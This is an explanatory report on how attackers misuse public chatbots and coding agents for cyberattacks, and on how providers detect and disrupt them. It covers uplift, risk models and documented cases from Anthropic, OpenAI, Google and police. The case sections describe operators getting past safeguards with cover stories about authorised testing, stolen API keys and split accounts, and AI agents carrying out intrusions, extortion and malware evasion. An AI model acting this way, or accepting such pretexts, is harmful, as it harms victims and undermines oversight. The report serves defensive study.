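# Misuse of public AI chatbots for cyberattacks: who can do it and what defences exist

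## What is a public chatbot, and why is help with security dual-use?

A public chatbot is a conversational AI service that anyone can use after signing up, free or for a small fee. Two well-known ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The user types a request in ordinary language, and a large language model writes an answer. The model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and code. People ask for recipes, essays and tax advice. They also ask why a program crashes, what a warning in a server's log means, and whether a piece of code has a flaw that an intruder could use.

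If an explanation of a security hole is good enough for the owner to close it, somebody else can usually use it to exploit the hole. Locksmiths and security consultants have long had this problem, but they can at least look at the client. A chatbot's provider, the company that runs the model as a service and can see and block its use, deals with strangers. How much it can learn about them depends a good deal on how they reach the model.

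### Four ways to reach a model

Most people use a chatbot through a chat window on a website or in a phone app. The model runs on the provider's computers, so every question and answer passes through them. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, run a classifier (a separate automated screen that labels requests, answers or accounts as suspicious), and close the account. It can also review past conversations. Anthropic keeps a record of consumer chats, and under the policy in its *Is my data used for model training?*, it may analyse conversations flagged for safety review to get better at enforcing its rules.

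Software developers often use a programming interface instead, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. A travel company might build its booking assistant this way. The provider still runs the model and can cut off the travel company, which is its customer, but it may not know who is typing. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, and the logs may include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers. OpenAI approves some businesses for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs. It then makes those businesses responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules.

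Under zero retention, automated screens still check each exchange, but the provider can't compare today's request with last week's. Providers and their business customers disagreed over this in 2026. In June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*), and businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic had announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control, and that it let eligible customers go without retention until that system was ready. OpenAI had previewed something similar in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's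 staff learn only the type and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

A coding agent uses the same kind of model, but it runs commands and carries out tasks itself instead of only answering. If the user wants to know why a program crashes, the agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, comes with OpenAI's agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. In May 2026 the company also added Codex to the ChatGPT phone app, according to Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026).

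An agent can work on the user's own machine while the model that directs it stays with the provider. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, therefore sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. For people on consumer plans, Anthropic keeps this material for 30 days, or for five years if they let the company use it to improve its models. With Claude Science, an Anthropic agent for researchers, each request includes the conversation so far, the contents of files the model has read, and code and command output, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*. The provider therefore sees much of the work, but not what the user does by hand in another window. If the provider blocks the account, the agent stops at its next step because it needs the model to continue, but the effects of earlier commands remain. Agents can also run on the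 provider's computers, which gives the provider more control. Anthropic routes all outbound traffic from such sessions through a relay that logs it and helps to prevent abuse.

With an open-weight model, the provider drops out. The developer publishes the model's files, and anyone with a suitable computer can download them and run the model unsupervised. Nobody else sees the requests and there is no account to close, which makes these models an obvious fallback for someone whom a provider has thrown out. (Some companies host open-weight models as a service, and then the host can see the traffic.)

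### The stages of an attack

A cyberattack usually takes several steps. In an invented example, a criminal wants to steal a freight company's customer records, lock its computers and demand money. The criminal starts by finding out who works there and what systems they use (reconnaissance) and by renting a server and a web address (resource development). The criminal then breaks in, perhaps by getting an employee to type a password into a fake login page (initial access), and runs a malicious program on that employee's laptop (execution). Next, the criminal makes sure the access will survive a restart (persistence), tries to gain an administrator's powers (privilege escalation) and steals more usernames and passwords (credential access).

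All this has to look like normal activity (stealth), and the intruder may also break the security software so that nobody can trust what it shows (defense impairment). The intruder learns how the network is laid out (discovery), moves from the laptop to the server that holds the records (lateral movement), gathers them (collection) and copies them out (exfiltration). Throughout, the intruder sends instructions to the captured machines (command and control). Finally, the intruder locks the files and sends the demand (impact).

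The terms in brackets are the 15 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attackers' aims and methods. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, offers it as a common language for defenders. A tactic is the "why" of an action, in MITRE's wording, and a technique is a way of pursuing it. For example, phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, is one technique for initial access. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer systems. The April edition of *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split the tactic "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment that month. Most of the older evidence on chatbots therefore uses the older term.

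Real attacks skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. Dividing an attack into stages is still useful because a chatbot may help a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. Evidence that a model can write a good phishing email suggests that it may help someone get into the freight company's network, but doesn't show whether that person could find their way around it afterwards.

### The same request from two people

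A dual-use request is one that a defender and an attacker could both make in the same words. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot for a convincing email from a bank. One trains staff at a hospital and, with the management's agreement, will send the email to colleagues. Anyone who clicks on the link will land on a page explaining the warning signs they missed. The other is a fraudster who will send it to strangers and collect their passwords. Both need the email to be convincing, because neither the training nor the fraud works if the fake is obvious.

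Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the true intent behind a request "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. The trainer could add a sentence explaining the purpose, but the fraudster could type the same sentence. Models still seem to rely on the stated purpose. The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, each with a different preamble. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

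Some requests are much more clearly defensive or offensive than the bank email. People who want help tightening a company's access rules are almost always defenders, while those who want a program that picks out strangers' computers and breaks into them are almost always attackers. Linder and colleagues propose sorting requests by how much the answer would help an attack, how much it would help a defence, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. This helps with the clear cases, but for requests like the bank email, the provider has to look for evidence outside the request.

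A user's history can help show what they intend. Someone who asks for the bank email, then for the same email in six languages, then for a page that stores whatever visitors type, seems less likely to be a hospital trainer with each request. Anthropic says it retains data for this reason, because classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only across many requests. An attacker can make the pattern harder to see by spreading the work over several accounts, and a customer with zero retention leaves much less history to check.

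Knowing the target would often settle whether a request is legitimate, such as whether the email goes to colleagues or strangers, or whether the user owns the computer being tested. A user in a chat window doesn't have to mention a target, but an agent has to connect to one. The agent's provider is therefore more likely to notice the target, though a network address doesn't show who gave permission.

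A provider can also refuse fewer requests from a customer it has verified as a security firm, an arrangement called trusted access. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described how Anthropic sells the public a model called Fable and keeps Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. But someone other than the verified customer can gain access to an account. Willing reported that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers.

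The main difference between the trainer and the fraudster is that the hospital's management authorised the trainer's exercise. This is also the hardest fact for the provider to check, because the agreement is in a contract or an email between two other parties.

### Uplift

Even if the fraudster gets the email, we don't yet know how much the chatbot contributed. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have used, so any claim about uplift needs to state what those tools are. The fraudster could have used a search engine to find genuine bank emails to copy, used existing tools such as the ready-made phishing kits that criminals sell to one another, or hired someone to help, such as a translator who wouldn't ask what the email was for.

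Suppose 20 people in a thousand would fall for the email a fraudster could put together without a chatbot, and 25 would fall for the chatbot's version. The uplift is then five in a thousand. If the success rate is the same but the work takes ten minutes instead of two days, the uplift is in time and money, and the fraudster may use the savings to target more victims. Uplift also varies with the person, since someone writing in their first language gains less from a fluent draft than someone who barely speaks the victims' language.

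Catching an attacker using a chatbot therefore shows that they used it, but not that it gave them uplift. Once anyone can download a capable model, that model becomes part of the baseline of tools people "would otherwise have used". A public chatbot then provides less uplift, even though the attacker is no less dangerous.

### From questions to tasks, 2024 to 2026

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first public disclosures of state-linked hackers using a commercial AI service. Microsoft's security staff, who were tracking more than 300 hacking groups, traced activity from infrastructure they already knew and passed their findings to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) name five groups.

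| Group (Microsoft's name) | Linked to | Used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communication and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts and think tanks on defence; drafting text for phishing; reading up on publicly known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, by Microsoft's assessment its Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one posing as an international development agency; code for apps and websites; ways for malicious software to escape detection |
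| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation and text for deceiving targets |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing errors in code |

Most of these requests were dual-use. A radar engineer, a journalist or a student could have made many of them. The wording revealed the purpose in one case, when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked malicious, and the model declined.

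Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool", compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, and reported no significant attacks involving the models it monitored. OpenAI assessed uplift by comparing AI with the public tools attackers already had. Its earlier tests with outside security experts had found that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what tools without AI could already do, and the five groups' behaviour fitted that finding. Both companies had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, but their method is a bigger limitation. They started from the known infrastructure of known groups, so they were very unlikely to find a beginner with no record. The February disclosures are therefore good evidence of what five experienced teams tried in 2023,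 but weak evidence of how common misuse was.

OpenAI made further disclosures in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) that October and in a set of case studies, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the following February. The five groups had asked questions and then done the work themselves, but the product was changing. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in which the attackers had Claude Code carry out much of the operation. Linder and colleagues cite that case as proof that many requests, each contributing little, can add up to a serious attack. By October 2026 MITRE had added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack methods, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

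## How do easy access and popularity change the risk?

Public chatbots are easy to use and have many users. Easy access makes it easier to try an attack, while popularity increases the number of people who might try one and makes them harder to spot among other users. The two usually occur together, but either can exist without the other. An excellent free chatbot known to only a few thousand people would be easy to misuse, but few criminals would come across it. A chatbot that could discuss only recipes would pose hardly any risk, even with a billion users.

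### What access changes

Suppose a mechanic loses his job at a garage and wonders whether he could break into its booking system. Without a chatbot, he would have to find a guide he could follow, install unfamiliar software and perhaps ask strangers on a forum, who might ignore or cheat him. With a chatbot, he can ask in his own language, without installing anything, and have the same explanation repeated until he understands it. The chatbot may refuse, but he would find that out within a minute.

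A would-be attacker doesn't have to pay for ChatGPT or know English to use it. Advertising helps to keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, and that relative growth has been fastest in countries with lower levels of human development. Cybercrime markets still form largely around a shared language, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, and better translation could open them to more workers, customers and victims.

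The value of a chatbot's patient explanations is hard to measure. Raj's *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* explains that a beginner can ask a model to explain some code or help find a weakness in it, while an experienced hacker can use the same model to save hours of work. But Hughes and colleagues, who study the forums where cybercriminals talk and trade, found that newcomers valued the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge.

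### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with other services because some companies report weekly users, others report monthly users, and Anthropic publishes no total. The research firm Sensor Tower used one method for every app and estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million, so the number of users is uncertain. Adding the figures together would also double-count people who use two chatbots.

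Most people use chatbots for ordinary things. OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied what people did with ChatGPT in 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of conversations, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%, according to a summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. These categories don't show how much misuse there is, because a phishing email would count as writing and a question about a known software flaw would count as seeking information.

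People also change how they use chatbots over time. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as at the start. Someone who misuses a chatbot may therefore have joined for something harmless, such as finding recipes, and have months of innocent history on the account.

### A simple model of misuse

We can put access and popularity into one formula:

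**added successful attacks = users × share who attempt misuse × increase in their chance of success**

Popularity raises the risk by increasing the number of users. Easy access mainly raises the share of them who attempt misuse, because more people try when it takes little effort. The chatbot's uplift is how much it increases an attempt's chance of success.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a chatbot has one billion users and one in a million of them attempts a cyberattack in a given year. That makes 1,000 people. If each makes one attempt, and the chatbot raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the number of successful attacks rises by 20, from 10 to 30.

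Now compare a service open only to 10,000 vetted users, such as staff at security firms.

| Illustrative case | Users | Share who attempt misuse | People attempting | Chance of success | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% → 3% | 20 |
| Vetted service, same share | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% → 3% | 0.0002 |
| Vetted service, stronger model, some accounts in the wrong hands | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 20% → 60% | 4 |

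With the same share and the same uplift, the vetted service would add one successful attack every 5,000 years. Vetting might also lower the share, since people with a job and reputation to lose have reasons to behave. On these assumptions, a provider could give vetted users a much more powerful model and still add less risk than it does with the public model.

The last row is more worrying because a powerful model with restricted access is worth breaking in for, and people who go to that trouble are likely to be good at attacking computers. If they get hold of one account in a thousand, the vetted service adds four successes, which is within a factor of five of the number for the public chatbot with its billion users. Each of those four may also do more damage. The size of the user base matters a great deal if every service has the same share of attackers, but much less if attackers seek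 out particular services.

### Is the share constant?

The share of users who are attackers almost certainly changes as a chatbot becomes more popular. Multiplying the number of users by this share gives the number of attackers, but that only helps predict the effect of growth if the share stays roughly the same. When a chatbot grows from 100 million users to a billion, a constant share implies ten times as many attackers. But people who break into computers tend to be interested in computers, so many of them probably signed up early. The next 900 million users include many people who want help with everyday tasks such as writing letters. The number of attackers might therefore only double while the number of users grows tenfold.

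The share could also rise. A chatbot with a reputation for helping with attacks would draw in attackers out of proportion to its size.

Anthropic's account bans offer a rough check on whether one in a million is a sensible order of magnitude. Raj reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Sensor Tower puts Claude's monthly users at 245 million, which gives about 3.4 banned accounts per million users. The comparison is crude because one attacker may hold several accounts, Anthropic can't count the attackers it missed, and Claude had far fewer users a year earlier. If the true share were one in 100,000, the model would give 200 added attacks instead of 20.

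The formula also assumes that everyone who attempts misuse would have attempted it anyway, but the mechanic might not have. If easy access leads another 500 people to try, all of their successes are additional, because without it they would have made no attempts, rather than attempts with a 1% chance of success. At a 3% success rate they add 15 successes, raising the total from 20 to 35. Easy access could therefore matter even if the chatbot gave experienced attackers no help.

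### Other tools, and other limits

Attackers had plenty of tools before chatbots, including ready-made ones that beginners could use. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that touched on AI, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They found that AI coding tools gave people with little skill little benefit compared with scripts that others had already written. The tools were more useful to people who could already program, mostly for generic software work such as checking errors.

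This is good evidence against a large uplift for beginners in those years, and it is better than most because it comes from attackers' own conversations. It has an obvious gap, however. A beginner who learns from a chatbot instead of a forum won't appear on the forum. The sample also ends before much of the past year's progress in coding agents. (Experiments by the research organisation RAND test novices directly.)

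An average success rate can also hide which attackers benefit. A rise from 1% to 3% across 1,000 people might mean that 900 beginners go from no chance of success to a 1% chance, while 100 skilled attackers go from 10% to 21%. That would add nine successes among the beginners and 11 among the skilled attackers. The skilled attackers would probably have found the tool even if it weren't popular, so in this example popularity accounts for at most nine of the 20 extra successes.

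Attackers also compete for the same infected machines, servers and customers. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that such saturation, along with the models' safeguards, was limiting the growth of new harms. If 20 people attack the same badly protected shop, the shop doesn't lose its data 20 times over, so harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users.

A fuller model would count attempts and damage as well as people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four quantities:

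**expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose our 1,000 people each made two attempts a year without the chatbot and make four with it. If their chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 3%, their yearly successes rise from 20 to 120. The chatbot has added 100 successes, compared with 20 in the earlier example, although the number of attackers and the change in their chances are the same.

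Murray and colleagues applied their model to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the damage from each with almost no AI and with the best AI of late 2025. Expected damage rose in seven of the nine. The largest contributor to the increase varied by attack, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The estimators attributed this partly to the risk of police detection and a shortage of infrastructure.

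We shouldn't rely on the numbers. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and the increases they predicted were much larger than the language models' estimates. The human experts disagreed with one another far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and note that public data on the number of attackers is sparse. The number of attackers is therefore one of the hardest factors to estimate, and it is also the factor that popularity should affect most.

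Their model and the simple one mostly leave out defenders' reactions. Some of the billion users run small companies and ask how to fix their own systems. If they succeed, the attackers' chances fall, and the increase might be one percentage point instead of two.

### One company can see many attackers

Attackers are harder to spot among a popular chatbot's many users, but they also all go through one company. If the mechanic learns from a downloaded guide, nobody is likely to notice him until he tries to break into the garage's booking system. If he learns from the chatbot instead, that company handles all his questions and can close his account.

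Anthropic makes this argument most clearly about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Social media sites usually notice a campaign once its posts are circulating. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may see it earlier, while the organisers are still choosing targets and writing the material. The company can no longer see the campaign once it goes live. Cyberattacks also need preparation, and if the attacker uses a coding agent, the provider may see the attack itself.

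A provider can also connect attacks on different victims, each of which may know only about its own break-in. In one espionage case, Anthropic's investigators linked attacks on more than 20 organisations to the same operation. The company uses what it learns from such cases to improve its detection, so one attacker's mistakes can help expose the next, and a larger service has more cases to learn from.

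For this to work, attackers have to use the big services, and so far it seems that many do. Hughes and colleagues found that people in the criminal underground mostly adopted mainstream products rather than tools built for crime. Of the AI products they searched for by name, ChatGPT came up most often. WormGPT, a model that sellers promoted as free of safeguards, came up in fewer than 25 discussions at any time. The gap between ChatGPT and WormGPT is large, although discussing a product doesn't mean using it in an attack.

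Detection would reduce the added risk in the worked example, where 1,000 people succeed 10 times without the public chatbot and 30 times with it. Suppose the provider catches half of them before they do any harm and closes their accounts, and they go back to their old tools. Those 500 then succeed five times and the other 500 succeed 15 times, for a total of 20. The chatbot now adds 10 successes instead of 20.

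Suppose instead that the provider catches 800 and warns the intended victims in time, so that all 800 attempts fail. The remaining 200 people succeed six times in total, compared with 10 successes if there were no chatbot. On these numbers, a popular chatbot makes the world slightly safer if the provider stops more than two-thirds of attackers outright. It is unclear whether any provider comes close, because the attackers it misses don't appear in its records.

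Several things lower the rate at which providers catch attackers. Attackers combine AI with other tools and may use different models at different stages, as OpenAI noted in February 2026, so each provider may see only part of the work. An attacker using a stolen account looks like its owner, and no provider is monitoring an attacker who downloads a model. Finding 1,000 attackers among a billion users also means screening everyone else, and even a very accurate screen will flag many innocent users.

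### From explanations to labour

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it offered explanations. A novice could learn what to do, but he had to do it himself and ask again whenever he met an unfamiliar error message. A coding agent now does much of this work for him, reading the error and trying something else.

Anthropic saw the difference in operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some operators gave the agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left it to examine each system and write and run the scripts. Anthropic thinks that very often the operator may not have understood the systems under attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to estimate how often a beginner gets this far.

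Cheaper labour also changes which attacks are worthwhile. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes a day and has a 2% chance of bringing in $1,000. It earns $20 on average, which is poor pay for a day's work. If an agent can do the same job for $2 and ten minutes of the attacker's time, the attack becomes attractive, and the attacker can repeat it against 100 firms. Anthropic expects agents to make marginal targets worthwhile in this way, by reducing the skill and labour each campaign needs while the possible gains stay much the same. In the formula by Murray and colleagues, attempts per attacker would rise, but average damage might fall because the new victims are smaller.

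Until recently, far more people could use a coding agent than did. Even ChatGPT's free plan includes Codex, but earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over two million for Codex, or about one for every 450. Using 1.2 billion in the formula would therefore greatly overstate the number of people using coding agents. However, the share of attackers is probably higher among coding agent users than among chatbot users overall, because coding agent users already know how to work with code.

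General-purpose agents are now reaching people who don't program. In September OpenAI launched Dots for paying customers as an assistant for continuing tasks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said to expect a mass-market product eventually (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). On 2 December the company extended Dots to the ordinary Plus subscription worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives refund requests and flat-hunting as typical uses. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, is free. Neither company sells its assistant as a tool for attacking computers, but people who get used to handing over errands will more easily think of handing over other tasks,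 including attacks.

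## Who has been caught misusing chatbots for cyberattacks?

Providers and police say they have caught suspected Russian spies, professional extortionists, two Chinese undergraduates and a 15-year-old in Japan. Most of the public evidence comes from the providers' threat intelligence teams, which collect information on attackers, their methods and the traces they leave so that others can recognise them. These teams can read what an attacker typed, but they usually have to infer who the attacker is. Anthropic gives each attacker or group a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and many have no other public name.

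### State espionage groups

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed somebody using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

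The group clearly had skilled people, since it had built its own system for directing several copies of Claude. The copies mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download. The operators posed as employees of security firms when giving Claude instructions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person needed at most 20 minutes to decide what to take.

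Claude's output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it closed the group's accounts as it found them, notified the authorities and warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

In its September 2026 report, the company gives better grounds for attributing an operation, GTG-20006, to Russia. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, and the evidence was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Groups like this have long been able to write their own malicious software, but somebody had to rewrite it whenever security products began to detect it. GTG-20006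 used AI agents to do this, and they kept altering the software until the products no longer detected it. The agents also sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose each target and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Most of the targets were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, to reach the guests, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared what it knew with authorities and other companies, but the group can probably continue its work without those accounts.

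It can be hard to tell whether hackers work for a state. Anthropic traced another espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, and identified two of them as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group targeted about 50 organisations, took personal data on students from an education company and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Claude searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of the material the group collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Yet when its members broke into networks themselves, all the victims were in China, which is odd for a foreign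 espionage service. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio. Anthropic banned the accounts.

Google has found similar groups using Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code written to exploit them. APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from. Google disables the malicious accounts it finds. It also found that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

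### Professional criminals

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation, GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

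Anthropic hasn't said who this person was. They seem to have had hacking experience, because they gave Claude written instructions containing their preferred methods, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. The criminal set the aim and directed the operation, but Claude had a lot of freedom within those instructions. It broke into networks, decided which data to take, studied victims' finances to estimate what they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical traces with partners. It doesn't report whether any victim paid.

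A year later, the criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report were working on a larger scale. Several appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They seemed to use different tools and work separately, so Anthropic bases the link on their similar methods and aims. This is some evidence of a link, but criminals copy one another, and several crews could have read the same advice.

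Criminals were collecting exposed passwords and breaking into databases long before chatbots. The affiliates used Claude to do this faster and in systems that were new to them. One broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. People still decided what to do with the data. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

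Some of the affiliates also stole their victims' access to AI. A business that uses Claude through the programming interface has a secret key that identifies it for billing. One attacker ran operations with a stolen key for about three weeks, so the victim paid for attacks on other organisations. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it had linked to the affiliates and worked with victims and authorities to limit the damage.

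A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, targeted AI companies after earlier attacks on hotel-booking and financial firms. They had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. After stealing keys from an AI company, they used AI agents to attack about 30 others in four days, adapting one successful approach to each target. The attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that the attacker never got into its own.

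Google found that several prominent criminal groups planned to attack many victims at once through a flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The tool's maker didn't know about the flaw, which let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, although it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The attack code had the tidy, textbook style of a language model, with many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

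### People with little skill

The best-documented novice in the providers' reports sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic placed the seller, GTG-5004, in the United Kingdom and found advertisements on criminal forums dating back to January 2025. Prices ran from $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't write the encryption, or the parts that hid the program from security software, without Claude's help. Claude wrote the difficult code and fixed it when it failed, while the seller decided what to build and handled the marketing. Anthropic banned the account and added new ways to detect people making or uploading malicious software. It names no victims. The seller's customers would have carried out any attacks, and Anthropic could see less of their activity than of the seller's.

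The judgement that the seller was unskilled rests mainly on how they used Claude. This is reasonable evidence, but an expert who asks the model to do everything can look like a novice in a chat log.

Anthropic drew the same inference about North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. North Korea used to train such workers for years, but these workers seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. They still passed interviews and kept their jobs. Someone who works for a state therefore isn't necessarily skilled. Their main crime was fraud, not hacking, and their wages helped to fund weapons programmes. Anthropic banned their accounts.

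Police can find out more about a suspect's background than a provider can. In July 2026, police in Japan arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. The student allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software that deleted 46,812 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026), and faces a charge of business obstruction. The attack exploited a flaw in the service in 2025, according to *مراهق ياباني ينفذ هجوما سيبرانيا بمساعدة « تشات جي بي تي »* from the Moroccan outlet اليوم 24. The student's age doesn't settle how much ChatGPT contributed, because some teenagers were skilled enough to break into companies long before it existed.

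In another case, an adult amateur used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into 14 companies, as Kashif (2026) reports in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. Ahmed (2026) writes in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that the agents made up for the hacker's lack of skill but not for the hacker's carelessness.

South Korea made its first arrests for large-scale hacking with generative AI in October 2026. Seoul police accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The group demanded 360 million won from 38 of the organisations, or about 9.5 million won each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police sent the alleged ringleader, who is 32,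 to prosecutors in custody and were still questioning the other six.

The ringleader had studied arts and sports and learned hacking from videos and blogs, but had then spent 2019 to 2022 carrying out simulated attacks for a security company, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. Most novices don't have three years of professional practice, so Korean coverage was misleading when it presented the ringleader as proof that anybody can now be a hacker. The headline of 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, uses almost those words and stresses, accurately, that the suspect had no degree in computing.

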